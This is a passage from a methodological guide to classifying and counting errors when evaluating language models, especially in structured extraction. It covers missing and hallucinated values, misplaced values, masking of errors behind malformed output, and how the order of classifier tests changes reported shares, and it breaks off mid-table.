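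Neither coverage nor agreement shows why a failure happened. In *Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation*, Pi, Yang and colleagues (2026) judge a set of categories by its coherence and how well it covers the material, but they judge a claim about a mechanism by the evidence for that mechanism. A category such as "Specification Misinterpretation" suggests a mechanism, so it needs separate evidence for that mechanism.

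### Keeping, splitting and merging

Suppose an evaluator has read 200 faulty book records and has a long list of candidate error types. Five considerations help the evaluator decide which to count.

A type needs a definition that people can apply without guessing. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* gives each of its types a decision rule and examples that pass and fail. If people still can't agree, evaluators may have to stop counting the type separately. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two annotators label 200 agent runs with 12 failure types. Agreement (kappa) was below 0.5 for six of the types, which the researchers combined into "Others" in their results.

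Types are also worth separating if they need different repairs. The scholarly question-answering schema separates incorrect answers from incomplete ones partly for this reason. A wrong figure needs checking against the source, while a missing detail may need a more specific prompt or better extraction. Cemri and colleagues organise their whole list by whether the repair would go in the software around the agents, the role of a particular agent, or the knowledge needed for the task. Evaluators can usually merge two types that would lead to the same change.

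Error types that share a remedy are still worth counting separately when some harm the user more than others. A wrong page count and a wrong price might have the same remedy, but a bookseller would want to count them separately. Some types may do almost no harm. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines debates in which several models try to agree on an answer. In a sample of 500 debates that ended with the right answer, 91% contained at least one error.

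Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both successful and failed debates. "Premature consensus", in which the models agree before checking the answer, appeared in 20% of successes and 71% of failures. A developer who wants to know why debates fail would therefore learn more from counting premature consensus than from counting reasoning errors. Only the large differences mean much, because the labelling model was told that something had gone wrong in the failed debates.

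A type also needs enough cases to be informative. Three examples give little evidence of how common an error is, although a rare error that could harm someone should still be counted separately. A very large type may need splitting. Pitre and colleagues subdivided any type with more than 600 entries. They split premature consensus, which appeared in 1,913 of their 3,211 failures, into four types, including agreeing because others agree and holding on to an early answer. The evaluator should keep such a division only if it meets the other tests.

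Finally, the evaluator should be able to say where the error could have occurred, which is hard for a category like "carelessness". A page count can be missing only from a record whose source gives one, so the evaluator can count the opportunities for that error.

The table applies these tests to some candidates from the imagined book records.

| Candidate | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Page count missing | Keep | A program can find it, and the opportunities are countable |
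| Wrong year | Split into "year of another edition" and "other wrong year" | The first may need a clearer instruction about which edition to use |
| Author's first name misspelt; author's surname misspelt | Merge | The repair is the same, unless users search by surname |
| Invalid ISBN, seen twice | Keep | It is rare, but a bad ISBN could lead to an order for the wrong book |
| Careless answer | Drop | Readers would have to guess at the cause |

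The choice of categories depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A developer might want to know which edition a wrong year came from, but a buyer choosing between two models might need only the number of wrong years.

### When to stop reading

A common piece of advice is to begin with at least 100 traces. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, which repeats it, notes that nobody has measured whether this is the right number. Probability gives a rough guide. If a type appears in a proportion *p* of failures, the chance that a random sample of *n* failures contains no example of it is

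(1 − *p*)^*n*.

A sample of 100 failures has about a 5% chance of missing an error type that appears in 3% of failures. If the type appears in only 1%, the chance of missing it is 37%, and the evaluator needs about 300 failures to reduce that to 5%. A sample of 100 is therefore enough to find most common types, but it will miss many rare ones.

Pitre and colleagues measured the effect on their own list by drawing random samples of different sizes from the 3,211 failed debates and counting how many of their 26 detailed labels appeared in each.

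| Failures sampled | Detailed labels found |
|---|---|
| 50 | 80.8% |
| 200 | 91.9% |
| 500 | 95.4% |
| 2,000 | 99.2% |
| 3,211 | 100% |

Even the samples of 50 contained every broad category. The labels that took longest to appear were very rare ones, such as misreading a tool's output, which occurred in only 14 debates.

These figures partly supply the curve that Arbuzov and colleagues found missing, but they only show how quickly a sample recovers an existing list. The last row has to be 100% because the list came from those same 3,211 failures, so it doesn't show that there are no other types.

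A better test of completeness is to have people describe the errors without seeing the list, so that it can't shape their descriptions. Pitre and colleagues had three annotators describe what went wrong in each of 200 failed debates before showing them the categories. Of the errors they described, 93.4% matched a detailed label and 98.1% matched a broad category. This test can still overstate completeness, because whoever matches the descriptions to the labels can accept a loose fit.

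Many teams stop reading when new cases add no new error types, as the annotators did in *AgentRx*. If a fresh random batch of *n* failures contains no new type, the evaluator can be about 95% confident that types missing from the list account for less than 3/*n* of all failures. This approximation is less accurate for small batches. The limit is 3% with 100 failures and about 26% with 10, so a small batch with no new types is weak evidence that the list is complete. The calculation applies only to the system and task that produced the sample, so a new field or model is a reason to start reading again.

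### Reporting what doesn't fit

Some failures will remain unclassified. An error may be clear but fit no type on the list, or the output may contain too little information for anyone to tell what went wrong. An error may also belong to a known type that is too rare, or too hard to label, to report separately. A single "other" figure combines these cases, although a developer would respond to each differently.

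ErrorAtlas gives separate counts for some of the errors its final categories don't cover. Of its 7,049 errors, 1 fitted no category and 48 were "hard to analyze". A further group belonged to rare or uninformative categories that the final list leaves out. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues give a total of 295 for this group, but it isn't clear whether that includes the other 49. Coverage is 95.8% if it does and 95.1% if it doesn't, and neither matches the reported 95.2%. The discrepancy is tiny, but listing each group's count would have avoided it.

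The "Others" category in Shi and colleagues' results contains six defined types that the annotators couldn't label consistently, so a large value wouldn't mean that the list of error types was incomplete.

Coverage also depends on whether the person or model assigning labels can leave an error unlabeled. When Ashury-Tahan and colleagues ran ErrorMap on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the results resembled an earlier analysis by hand, except that the human analysts had put 10% of errors under "Other" and ErrorMap had no such category. The instructions are to choose the most appropriate category, which encourages the model to place every error somewhere. Pitre and colleagues instead let their models leave a description unmatched, then grouped the unmatched descriptions to look for new types.

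An evaluator can do the same by hand. In *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation* (2025), which classifies reasoning steps rather than errors, the annotators marked some traces as "pending". They later added a category for checking code style and classified all the pending traces using the revised list. An evaluator who is counting errors should also recheck the outputs that were already labeled, since some may contain the new type too.

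## Which error types recur when a model has to fill in fields?

Evaluators of extraction systems tend to list similar error types. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), which tests extraction from long PDF documents, separates structural errors, omissions, hallucinations and inaccurate values. Singh and colleagues report five types that cover largely the same errors. The lists are similar because an answer made of named fields can go wrong in only a few ways that a program can detect.

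| Error type | Test | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed output | A program can't read the output in the required format | Format rules |
| Missing field | The reference has a value, and the output omits the field or leaves it empty | Reference |
| Hallucinated field name | The output contains a field that the schema doesn't | Schema |
| Hallucinated value | The source is silent on the field, and the output fills it | Reference that marks silence |
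| Wrong value | The output and the reference both have a value, and the two differ even after conversion to the same data type | Reference and a rule for comparing values |
| Misplaced value | A value that belongs in one place appears in another | Reference |
| Data-type confusion | The value has a different data type from the one in the schema, such as "42" for 42 | Schema |
| Category confusion | The output identifies the right item but gives it the wrong category, such as a company labelled as a place | Reference |

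Most of these tests still leave the evaluator something to decide.

### Malformed output

Models sometimes wrap a correct JSON object in a sentence of explanation. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) extracts the JSON from such a reply so that it can still score the answer. A stricter program would classify the same reply as malformed.

Evaluators should also separate malformed outputs from cases where the model produced no output. Ferguson and colleagues made 210 extraction attempts with six models, and 103 produced no valid output. In 31 of these, the text had a stray comma before a closing bracket, and in 9 it broke off early. Of the other 63, the model returned an empty response in 41, and the provider rejected the input as too long in 22. Stray commas and rejected inputs both lower the validity rate, but a developer would fix them in different ways.

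### Missing fields and hallucinated values

An output can treat a field in three ways: it can give a value, give null (an explicit "nothing here"), or leave the field out. Ferguson and colleagues keep all three apart, which lets them distinguish omission from hallucination. Combined with what the source contains, they give six cases:

| | Output gives a value | Output gives null | Output leaves the field out |
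|---|---|---|---|
| **Source gives the value** | Correct or wrong value | Missing field | Missing field |
| **Source is silent** | Hallucinated value | Correct | Correct, unless the schema requires the field |

A model can also say in words that a field has no value. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) gave models support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed, with a form that required a quotation from the customer. GPT-5.5 didn't invent a quotation in any of 20 trials, and instead wrote phrases such as "no quote available" in the field. A program that accepts only null as an empty field would count these honest answers as hallucinated values.

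The evaluator also needs to decide when a source doesn't give a value for a field. In *RxScribe Bench*, Somil, Saini and colleagues (2026) had models transcribe handwritten prescriptions from Indian clinics. Annotators marked each field as clear, partly legible, blurred or not visible. A model that fills in a field that isn't visible has fabricated a value, while a model that leaves a blurred field blank has missed one, because the annotators could recover the information.

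One field, the active ingredient, doesn't fit this scheme. Prescriptions usually give only a drug's brand name, so the model must supply the ingredient from its own knowledge. Because a strict test for hallucination would count even correct ingredients as errors, Somil and colleagues count an ingredient as fabricated only if it doesn't match those they accept for that drug.

Some benchmarks can't detect hallucinated values. In *LLMStructBench*, every message contains all the information the form requires, so a model could do well there and still invent values whenever a real message leaves something out.

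### Wrong values and misplaced values

The number of values counted as wrong depends on how the program compares them with the correct ones. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) found 23 apparent content errors when it required exact matches. Ten disappeared when the program ignored capitals, spaces and punctuation, so that "TechCorp Inc." matched "TechCorp Inc".

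Ignoring formatting doesn't resolve every case. Singh and colleagues consider "First of December" faithful to "December 1st", but in one of their real errors, a target age of "15 to 35 years" became "25 to 35". The two answers look about equally close to their references, so a single similarity measure could easily treat them alike. Ferguson and colleagues instead attach a rule to each field in the schema. Identifiers must match exactly, amounts may differ by a small margin, and a language model judges whether two pieces of free text mean the same thing.

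A model can also put a correct value in the wrong place. In *Right Values, Wrong Places*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models a flat list of records and asked them to arrange the records in a nested structure, for example by school, class and student. The models received every value and every rule for placing it, and a short program could have done the job perfectly. In the main test, with 48 records per task, Gemma 4 12B kept 97.2% of the values but put only 53.4% in the right place.

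Zhang and colleagues identify two ways a model can misplace values. It can put a record in the wrong group, such as a Class 1 student under Class 2, or build the groups incorrectly, for example by placing a school outside the list of schools. In both cases the fields of a record usually move together. Across four versions of the task, the researchers could trace 80.8% of the misplaced values to a single source, and 98.6% of those had moved with the rest of their record. Each record had four fields of content, so one mistake usually produced four misplaced values.

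The tracing works because no value appears twice in a task. In ordinary data, two students might both have the grade "B", and if the output swaps their records, nobody can tell from the grades alone. Even with unique values, a program that checks only whether each place has the right content will report misplaced values, such as the two film directors listed in reverse order, as wrong or missing.

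### Two kinds of type confusion

Data-type confusion and category confusion have similar names but are detected differently. If a model returns the string "42" where the schema requires a number, a validator can report the error without knowing the right answer. If the model labels a company as a place, the label is a valid string and may be one of the schema's allowed categories, so only a reference answer can show that it is wrong.

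The test for data types should be separate from the test for values. Tenckhoff and colleagues call the string "42" in place of the number 42 a "coercible mismatch", because the two match once converted to text. They give it a fifth of the credit for a correct value. If the types differ and the contents still don't match after conversion, they call it a "type error" and give no credit. The year in the faulty book record would be a type error, although that label doesn't show that the date is also wrong.

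Category confusion is common in named-entity recognition, the task of finding names and terms in a text and assigning each to a category. Volkanovska, in *A Study of Errors in the Output of Large Language Models*, tested two GPT-4o models and two Llama 3.1 models, all now well behind the state of the art, on scientific texts about climate and biodiversity. Each incorrect prediction falls into one of four classes, depending on whether the reference contains the phrase and whether the category is on the permitted list:

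| | Category is on the list | Category is not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| **Phrase is in the reference** | Source of confusion | New category |
| **Phrase is not in the reference** | Possible candidate | Pure noise |

The top left class is category confusion, where the phrase is right and the category is permitted but wrong for that phrase. Errors in the two classes on the right were rare, and some were only spelling mistakes, such as "climate-greenhouse-gasses".

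"Possible candidates" are phrases for which the reference might be wrong. For example, the models labelled "guinea pig" and "termites" as organisms, which seems right, but the annotators hadn't marked them. Other phrases differ from the reference only in their boundaries. A model wrote the name of a climate model as "WRF-UCM", which failed the strict match because the reference has spaces around the hyphen ("WRF - UCM").

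The four classes are mutually exclusive, but Volkanovska also counts missed entities, which are reference entities with no exact match for both phrase and category. If a model labels a company as a place, the prediction is a source of confusion and the correct pair is missed, so the same mistake appears in two columns. The study gives missed entities as a percentage of the entities in the reference, and the other classes as percentages of the model's predictions. Adding the columns would therefore count some mistakes twice and combine percentages that have different denominators.

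### Which types can occur together

Some pairs of errors can't occur in the same field because their tests have contradictory conditions. The table applies to outputs that an evaluator can read.

| Pair in one field | Possible? | Reason or example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing field and hallucinated value | No | The source either gives the value or is silent |
| Missing field and wrong value | No | The output has no value to compare |
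| Hallucinated value and wrong value | No | The reference has no value to compare |
| Missing field and data-type confusion | Only if null counts as a data type | Null in a numeric field could fail both tests |
| Hallucinated value and data-type confusion | Yes | "320", as text, for a page count that the source doesn't give |
| Wrong value and data-type confusion | Yes | "1978", as text, for 1987 |
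| Misplaced value and wrong value | Yes | The author's name in the title field |

Null values need an explicit counting rule. If the schema requires a number, a validator will report null as a wrong data type, and a comparison with the reference will report a missing field. The simplest solution is to count null only as a missing field.

Misplaced values overlap with nearly every other error type. If the author's name is in the title field and the author field is empty, the record has one misplaced value, one wrong value and one missing field. If the name is in a field for which the source gives no value, it also counts as a hallucinated value. Zhang and colleagues warn that their labels, such as omission, duplication and displacement, can overlap and should not be added up. One solution is to look for misplaced values first and leave the affected fields out of the other counts. Similarly,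 when a model returns the right content in the wrong kind of container, Somil and colleagues record a structural error but not a fabrication, because the page supports the content.

A hallucinated field name and a missing value can't occur in the same field, because the schema doesn't contain the hallucinated field. They often occur in the same output, however. For example, a model that writes "page_count" instead of "pages" adds a field that isn't in the schema and leaves "pages" without a value. In a form, category confusion is a wrong value in a field that holds a category.

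A single output can contain any combination of these errors unless it is malformed, in which case the evaluator can't test any of its fields.

### One failure behind five rates

Singh and colleagues give figures for five failure types on their 5,000 text records. GPT-OSS 20B has the worst result for each. Except for the parse failure rate, each rate below is 100% minus the published score.

| Failure type | Best model | GPT-OSS 20B |
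|---|---|---|
| Parse failures (malformed outputs) | 0% | 13.2% |
| Schema violations | 0.03% | 14.2% |
| Missing paths (missing fields) | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| Type mismatches | 0.03% | 14.2% |
| Value errors | 17.0% | 30.7% |

For GPT-OSS, the first four of the five rows mostly describe one problem, which is invalid JSON. An output that can't be parsed also fails the schema check and then scores zero for fields and values. Only about one percentage point of the schema violations comes from outputs that are valid JSON.

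The type mismatches add no information beyond the schema score, because the published type score equals the schema score to three decimal places for every model. If the type score measured the share of values with the right data type, an output with one value of the wrong type out of ten would lose only a tenth of its credit, and the two scores would differ.

The value errors are also partly structural. Singh and colleagues describe 17% to 31% of values as incorrect despite valid structure, but nearly half of GPT-OSS's shortfall comes from outputs that failed the schema check. Among its outputs that passed, the shortfall is about 19%. GPT-5.4 passed almost every time, so its 17.5% shortfall reflects content, and the two models are much closer on content than they appear in the table.

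### Percentages that add up to more than 100

Tenckhoff and colleagues show directly how often error types occur in the same output. They started with complete JSON records, had GPT-4o turn each into an email, and checked the emails by hand. The five tasks, such as support tickets and equipment loans, have 199 tests each (995 in total). The researchers then gave the emails to 22 open-weight models, and to GPT-4o for comparison, and asked for the original records.

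Their program compares each output with the reference and looks for three main types of error:

- **Missing key:** the reference has a field that the output lacks.
- **Missing value:** a value is absent, either because its key is missing or because the key is present with null.
- **Wrong value:** the value differs from the reference. This type includes data-type confusions.

The Venn diagrams for the DeepSeek-R1 family of models have one circle for each error type. An output belongs in a circle if it contains at least one error of that type, so it can be in two or three circles. The diagrams leave out perfect outputs and those that failed outright, for example because the JSON was unreadable. The percentages below are shares of the remaining outputs when the prompt contained the schema and an example but no software enforced the schema.

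| Model size (parameters) | Outputs with errors | Missing key | Missing value | Wrong value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 790 | 36.8% | 18.9% | 76.7% | 132.4% |
| 7 billion | 601 | 1.2% | 16.0% | 91.5% | 108.7% |
| 8 billion | 611 | 0.0% | 5.7% | 97.2% | 102.9% |
| 14 billion | 561 | 0.2% | 7.7% | 96.4% | 104.3% |
| 32 billion | 666 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 98.3% | 103.4% |
| 70 billion | 538 | 0.2% | 6.7% | 97.8% | 104.7% |

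The sums exceed 100% because some outputs have more than one type of error. For the smallest model, the percentages correspond to 291, 149 and 606 outputs, for a total of 1,046 labels on 790 outputs.

The first row also contradicts the definitions. If every missing key counts as a missing value, the percentage for missing values can't be smaller than the percentage for missing keys. But the row lists 18.9% for missing values and 36.8% for missing keys.

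The diagram shows 389 outputs with only wrong values and 46 with only missing values. Together with the 291 that have a missing key, these make up 726 of the 790 outputs, so the other 64 must have both missing and wrong values but no missing key. Of the 149 outputs counted as having missing values, that leaves 39 (149 − 46 − 64) that also have a missing key. Under the definition, all 291 outputs with a missing key should be counted as having missing values too.

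The most likely explanation is that the program counted a missing value only when the key was present and set to null. Under the published definition, every output except the 389 with only wrong values would have a missing value. That is 401 outputs, or 51%, instead of 18.9%. A reader who used the published definition to interpret the 18.9% would badly underestimate how often this model left information out.

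The diagrams can also mislead readers about how errors change with model size. Counting every output with a wrong value gives 606, 550, 594, 541, 655 and 526, in order of model size, which shows no steady rise. Tenckhoff and colleagues describe a steady rise from 389 outputs for the smallest model to 632 for the 32-billion-parameter model, then a fall to 501 for the largest, but these figures include only outputs with wrong values and no other type of error. The narrower count leaves out the smallest model's many outputs with both wrong values and missing information.

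### What happens when software enforces the schema

A developer can put the schema in the prompt and hope the model follows it, or use constrained decoding, which blocks any token (a small piece of text the model writes) that would break the schema. Tenckhoff and colleagues compared the two approaches across their models. In both cases, the prompt contained the schema and an example.

| | Schema in the prompt only | Schema also enforced |
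|---|---|---|
| Perfect outputs | 7,791 | 7,646 |
| Failed outputs, mostly unreadable | 1,597 | 18 |
| Missing keys or values | 2,879 | 1,169 |
| Wrong values or extra keys | 14,171 | 20,652 |

The first two rows count outputs and the last two count individual errors. Enforcement nearly eliminated failed outputs and more than halved the missing information, but content errors rose by 46% and the number of perfect outputs fell slightly. Some of that rise isn't real, because an evaluator can now see errors in outputs that were previously unreadable.

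The results for single models help to separate the two effects. With DeepSeek-R1 14B, only one output failed without enforcement, so enforcement could reveal almost no hidden errors. But perfect outputs fell from 433 to 364 and outputs with wrong values rose from about 541 to 631, so enforcement came with new errors for this model.

The 1.5-billion model followed a different pattern. Missing keys disappeared, while the number of outputs with a wrong value barely changed, from 606 to 603. The share of faulty outputs with a wrong value rose from 76.7% to 99.7% because the other types of error had gone.

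Other studies found that enforcing a schema had little effect on content or improved it. Singh and colleagues tested three models on meeting transcripts, and enforcement changed the share of correct values by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. In *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, between 11% and 13% of the cells in a travel agent's flight listings were wrong, whether the model wrote a plain table, a block of JSON or JSON with an enforced schema.

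Chavan tested five small models on 14 tasks. Enforcing the schema raised the share of outputs that satisfied it to 100% for every model. Two models had written prices on a receipt as text, such as "4.98" or "$4.98". With the schema enforced, they wrote the prices as numbers, and all their values for that task were correct.

Enforcement reduced errors less when the schema allowed them. One task required a web search and an email, but the schema accepted a list with a single action. The smallest model left out the email with or without enforcement. Another model included both actions but wrote "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." as the body of the email. The scoring program still gave it full marks because every required part was present. A test for missing fields can't detect this kind of error. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* likewise found that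 some calls to software tools still had wrong arguments after enforcement, including a wrong value from the permitted list.

Enforcement can also create structural failures. When Ferguson and colleagues switched to the providers' own enforcement, valid outputs fell from 107 to 77 out of 210. Most of the net loss came from the résumé schema, which all the providers rejected, so its valid outputs fell from 26 to none.

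Usman gives the clearest evidence that the form itself can change the type of error, because the study varied the answer format but kept the source and question the same. Thirteen models read a social media post that showed the number of replies but none of their text, and had to describe the public reaction. GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 2% of trials when it answered in free prose, and in none when the form allowed "insufficient evidence". When the form required a sentiment from a fixed list, it invented a reaction in all 40 trials.

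Claude Haiku 4.5 refused all 40 times to fill in the same form and explained why in prose. A program that expects JSON would record 40 malformed outputs for Haiku and 40 hallucinated values for GPT-5.5, although both models were given the same badly designed form. Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes responded to the untranscribed support tickets with valid JSON in its own format, with a status of "insufficient_data". A strict validator would report missing fields and hallucinated field names, though the answer was honest and a program could read it.

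An option to decline didn't help every model. Even with that option on the form, all nine open-weight models invented a reaction in 60% to 100% of trials. Evaluators who compare counts of hallucinated values therefore need to know which fields were required and whether the form had an option for missing evidence.

### Ten outputs to count

In an invented example, a model fills in ten book records, each with a title, author, year and page count. The schema allows null, so the model can leave a field empty. The source gives values for 34 of the 40 fields and no values for the other 6.

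Outputs 9 and 10 are malformed. They should have contained 7 of the given values, and the source is silent on their remaining field. The other eight outputs are readable, with 27 given values and 5 silent fields between them. They contain these errors:

| Output | Missing fields | Hallucinated values | Data-type confusions | Wrong values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
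| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **3** | **2** | **4** | **3** |

In output 3, one field has both a data-type confusion and a wrong value, because the year is wrong and the model wrote it as text. The hallucinated value is in another field. The readable outputs therefore have 12 labels on 11 faulty fields.

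If we count outputs instead, 2 have a missing field, 2 have a hallucinated value, 3 have a data-type confusion and 3 have a wrong value. These counts add up to 10 for only 6 outputs because outputs 1 and 2 each have two types of error and output 3 has three.

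## What happens to the counts when one error hides or causes another?

One error masks another when it prevents an evaluator from seeing it. In the ten book records, the readable outputs had three missing fields. The two malformed outputs should have contained seven values from the source, and any of these could also be missing, so the true number of missing fields is between three and ten. A labelling rule that keeps only one error per output can similarly make counts too low, even when every error is visible. Counts can also be too high, because one mistake can cause several others.

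### Errors inside a fence

Verma measured masking directly. Nine models answered general-knowledge or financial questions by identifying the people, places and other entities in the question, gathering facts about them, and writing an answer. Each of these three steps had its own schema, which the prompt included. Pydantic checked every output. If an output failed, the model received the error message and tried again, up to three more times. Of the 3,997 attempts, 1,126 failed.

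In 681 of the failures, the model put its JSON inside a Markdown fence, a pair of markers that tell software to display text as code. The prompt forbade fences, and the parser rejected any output that began with one. The classifier labeled these outputs only as "fenced". When Verma removed the fences and validated the contents, only 327 outputs (48.0%) passed. The other 354 had another error, nearly always a text over a length limit.

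| Error type | One label per failure | Adding errors found inside fences |
|---|---|---|
| Markdown fence | 681 | 681 |
| Text over a length limit | 263 | 590 |
| Value that breaks a required pattern | 126 | 152 |
| Missing field | 0 | 1 |
| All other types | 56 | 56 |
| **Total labels** | **1,126** | **1,480** |

Length violations rise from 23% to 52% of failures. The count of 590 may still be too low, because Verma looked for additional error types only inside fences. An unfenced output labelled as breaking a pattern could also have contained a text that was too long.

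A developer who saw only the first column might strip the fences automatically and expect all 681 failures to disappear, but 354 would remain. More than half of Claude Haiku 4.5's 640 fenced outputs contained a hidden error, compared with 4 of Claude Sonnet 5's 41.

Masking affected the retries too. All 475 of Haiku's first attempts were fenced, and the error message mentioned only invalid JSON, so the model got no feedback about length. By the third attempt the fences were gone, and every remaining failure was a length violation. Someone counting errors attempt by attempt would see length violations replace fences, although many of the length violations were there from the start.

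Haiku used up all its attempts in 24 cases, and each time the same field was too long on every attempt. In 23 of them, the model received only one message about the length limit before its final attempt. Verma suggests removing the fence before writing the error message, but didn't test whether this would help.

A validator can also hide errors by stopping early. Some of Verma's checks compared fields with each other, such as a stated number of facts with the list of facts. Pydantic ran these checks only after every individual field had passed. They found no mismatches, but 1,122 of the 1,126 failures never reached them. A zero in a table of errors can therefore mean that the check didn't run on the outputs most likely to fail it.

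### A prompt that seems to cause errors

Masking can make a harmless change look harmful. Verma tested three prompts with Haiku: the original, one with a stronger warning against fences, and one with examples of correct and incorrect formatting. The figures are percentages of all attempts.

| | Original | Sterner warning | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced | 49.0% | 33.9% | 25.0% |
| Length violation, visible | 14.4% | 16.4% | 22.7% |
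| Length violation, visible or hidden | 37.8% | 30.2% | 36.9% |
| All failures | 64.9% | 52.4% | 50.0% |

The third row shows that length violations were about as common with the examples as without them. The second row suggests that the examples led Haiku to write longer texts, but it more likely reflects the drop in fences, which left more of the existing violations visible.

The experiment can't establish what either new prompt does, because the original prompt had 1,066 attempts, the others had fewer than 200 each, and Verma didn't match the questions between prompts. But the experiment shows that visible length violations can rise by more than half without an increase in the total.

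### Hidden right answers

An unreadable output can also hide a correct answer. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) studied whether models improve when they review and revise their own answers. A program extracts the final answer from the model's text and counts the output as wrong if it can't find one. Accuracy can therefore rise after a revision only because the program can now find the answer.

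The researchers split the change in accuracy into three parts, each a proportion of all questions:

change in accuracy = *C* + *R* − *L*

- *C* covers questions where both answers are readable. It is the proportion that went from wrong to right minus the proportion that went from right to wrong.
- *R* is the proportion where the first answer was unreadable and the revised one is right.
- *L* is the proportion where the first answer was right and the revised one is unreadable.

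Suppose a model answers 100 questions and then revises every answer. Among the answers that are readable both before and after revision, it corrects three wrong ones and makes two right ones wrong. It also replaces seven unreadable answers with right ones and two right answers with unreadable ones. Accuracy rises by 1 + 7 − 2 = 6 percentage points, but only one of those points comes from changes between readable answers.

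In the 12 combinations of model and task with a substantial number of unreadable first answers, the effect of readability was generally larger than *C*. It could even reverse the conclusion about self-review, which seemed to do harm with prompts that often led to cut-off revisions but seemed to help once the prompts were repaired. *C* stayed small in both cases.

*C* is an imperfect measure of better reasoning, because a model can change its answer and make it readable in the same revision. As a check, Chen and colleagues used constrained decoding to get readable answers from reasoning the models had already written. This closed a median of 71% of the gap between the total change and *C*, so readability accounts for much of the apparent effect, but perhaps not all.

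Strict scoring by position can hide correct answers in a similar way. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a test of linguistic reasoning, compares each line of an answer with the line in the same position in the reference, so one missing line can make a whole set of items count as wrong, even if the later answers are right. Light repairs to the format raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1. The repairs didn't change outputs that were already clean, and they couldn't recover answers from empty outputs.

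### When the order of the tests decides the result

Under a precedence rule, a classifier tests for error types in a fixed order and assigns only the first label that matches. Beesetty's classifier used such a rule and tested first for "Compositional Collapse", which meant identifying part of a problem and then dropping or misusing it. "Reasoning Drift" meant a sound start followed by an error that spreads through the later steps, and "Format Instability" meant a broken output structure. The classifier labeled a failure "Mismodeling" if it found no evidence for any of these.

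The inspector had recorded evidence for each category separately, so the order of testing could be changed afterwards. Half of the failures (50.1%) had evidence for more than one category, nearly always Collapse and Drift. Collapse was the most common category in all twelve models when it was tested first, but testing Drift first made Drift the most common in eleven of them.

Beesetty then tried every order. Mismodeling applies only when no other category does, so its position makes no difference. That leaves six possible orders of the other three categories.

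| Category | Lowest share of failures | Highest share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional Collapse | 26.4% | 76.4% |
| Reasoning Drift | 14.9% | 64.7% |
| Format Instability | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Mismodeling | 8.5% | 8.5% |

Collapse led in three of the orders and Drift in the other three.

The top of each range is the category's share when it is tested first and collects every failure that meets its test. The bottom is its share when it is tested last and gets only the failures that meet no other test. So 76.4% of failures had some evidence of Collapse, and 26.4% had evidence of Collapse alone. An evaluator who has stored the result of every test can report these two numbers for each type without trying different test orders.

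The order also affects how the models compare. With Collapse first, Neural-Chat-7b had the highest share of Collapse, at 90.2%, and Claude Sonnet 5 had the second lowest, at 62.5%. With Drift first, Sonnet 5 had the highest share of Drift, at 51.6%, and Neural-Chat-7b had at most 26.1%. The two models changed places because 72.3% of Neural-Chat-7b's failures had evidence for more than one category, compared with 10.9% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5 was also the inspector, so it may have judged its own failures differently. Native speakers often disagreed with its Collapse labels too, so these figures are better evidence about the classification method than about the models.

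*Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (Prejzner, 2026) found the same problem in a different kind of task. It tested three Polish-language models, each at six levels of compression, on tasks that required calling software tools. On 25 tasks that involved arithmetic, a program labeled each failure with the first error it found, checking for a wrong final answer, then for malformed output, then for tool errors such as calls in the wrong order.

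For one model, PLLuM, 130 of the 140 failures were labeled as arithmetic errors, which the study calls "genuine arithmetic". But only 39 of the 140 matched a single type. Each failure takes the label of the first type it matches, so reversing the order in which the types are checked would relabel the other 101. In any chart made this way, only the failures with a single match would keep their labels if the order were reversed.

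As compression increased, the most common error label for a second model, Bielik-Minitron-7B, seemed to shift from malformed outputs at 8-bit to 5-bit precision, to arithmetic errors at 4-bit, and then to tool errors at 3-bit. But at 6-bit, none of the 21 failures matched only one type. The 3-bit result is more reliable because 13 of its 20 failures matched only one type.

Prejzner then counted every error the scoring program had recorded for PLLuM, instead of relying on single labels. At 8-bit precision, 74 errors concerned content and 29 concerned format. This supports the view that PLLuM mostly got the task wrong, regardless of the order of the tests.

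Some orders are still better than others. An early version of Verma's classifier checked the validator's errors first, so it labelled outputs that returned the schema itself as having missing fields. Checking the form of the text first described these failures more usefully, but it also hid the length violations inside fences. The errors an order hides therefore need to be counted separately, even when there are good reasons for choosing that order.

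### When one error causes several others

Suppose a model reads the details of the wrong edition and so gives the wrong year, page count and ISBN for a book. The record has three wrong values, but they all come from one mistake. Someone correcting the database needs the number of wrong values, while a developer looking for the cause needs the number of underlying mistakes.

Bielik-Minitron-7B made a similar mistake. When calling a third tool, it often put the tool's name in the wrong part of the request. The program rejected the request, which counted as a format error. Because the tool never ran, the required sequence of calls was incomplete, which counted as a tool error. At 8-bit precision, 18 of the model's 21 failures on the arithmetic tasks included both kinds of error.

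In a group of six tasks where this happened every time, software that rewrote the faulty requests turned five failures into successes. This is good evidence that the format error caused the tool errors, although the six tasks contained only three different prompts.

Chains of errors can be much longer when agents work through many steps. The annotators for *AgentRx* marked every failure in a run, including those the agent later recovered from. They then labeled the run with only the category of its critical failure, the earliest one the agent did not recover from. How this affects the counts depends on the system.

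| System | Type of task | Runs | All failures | Failures per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
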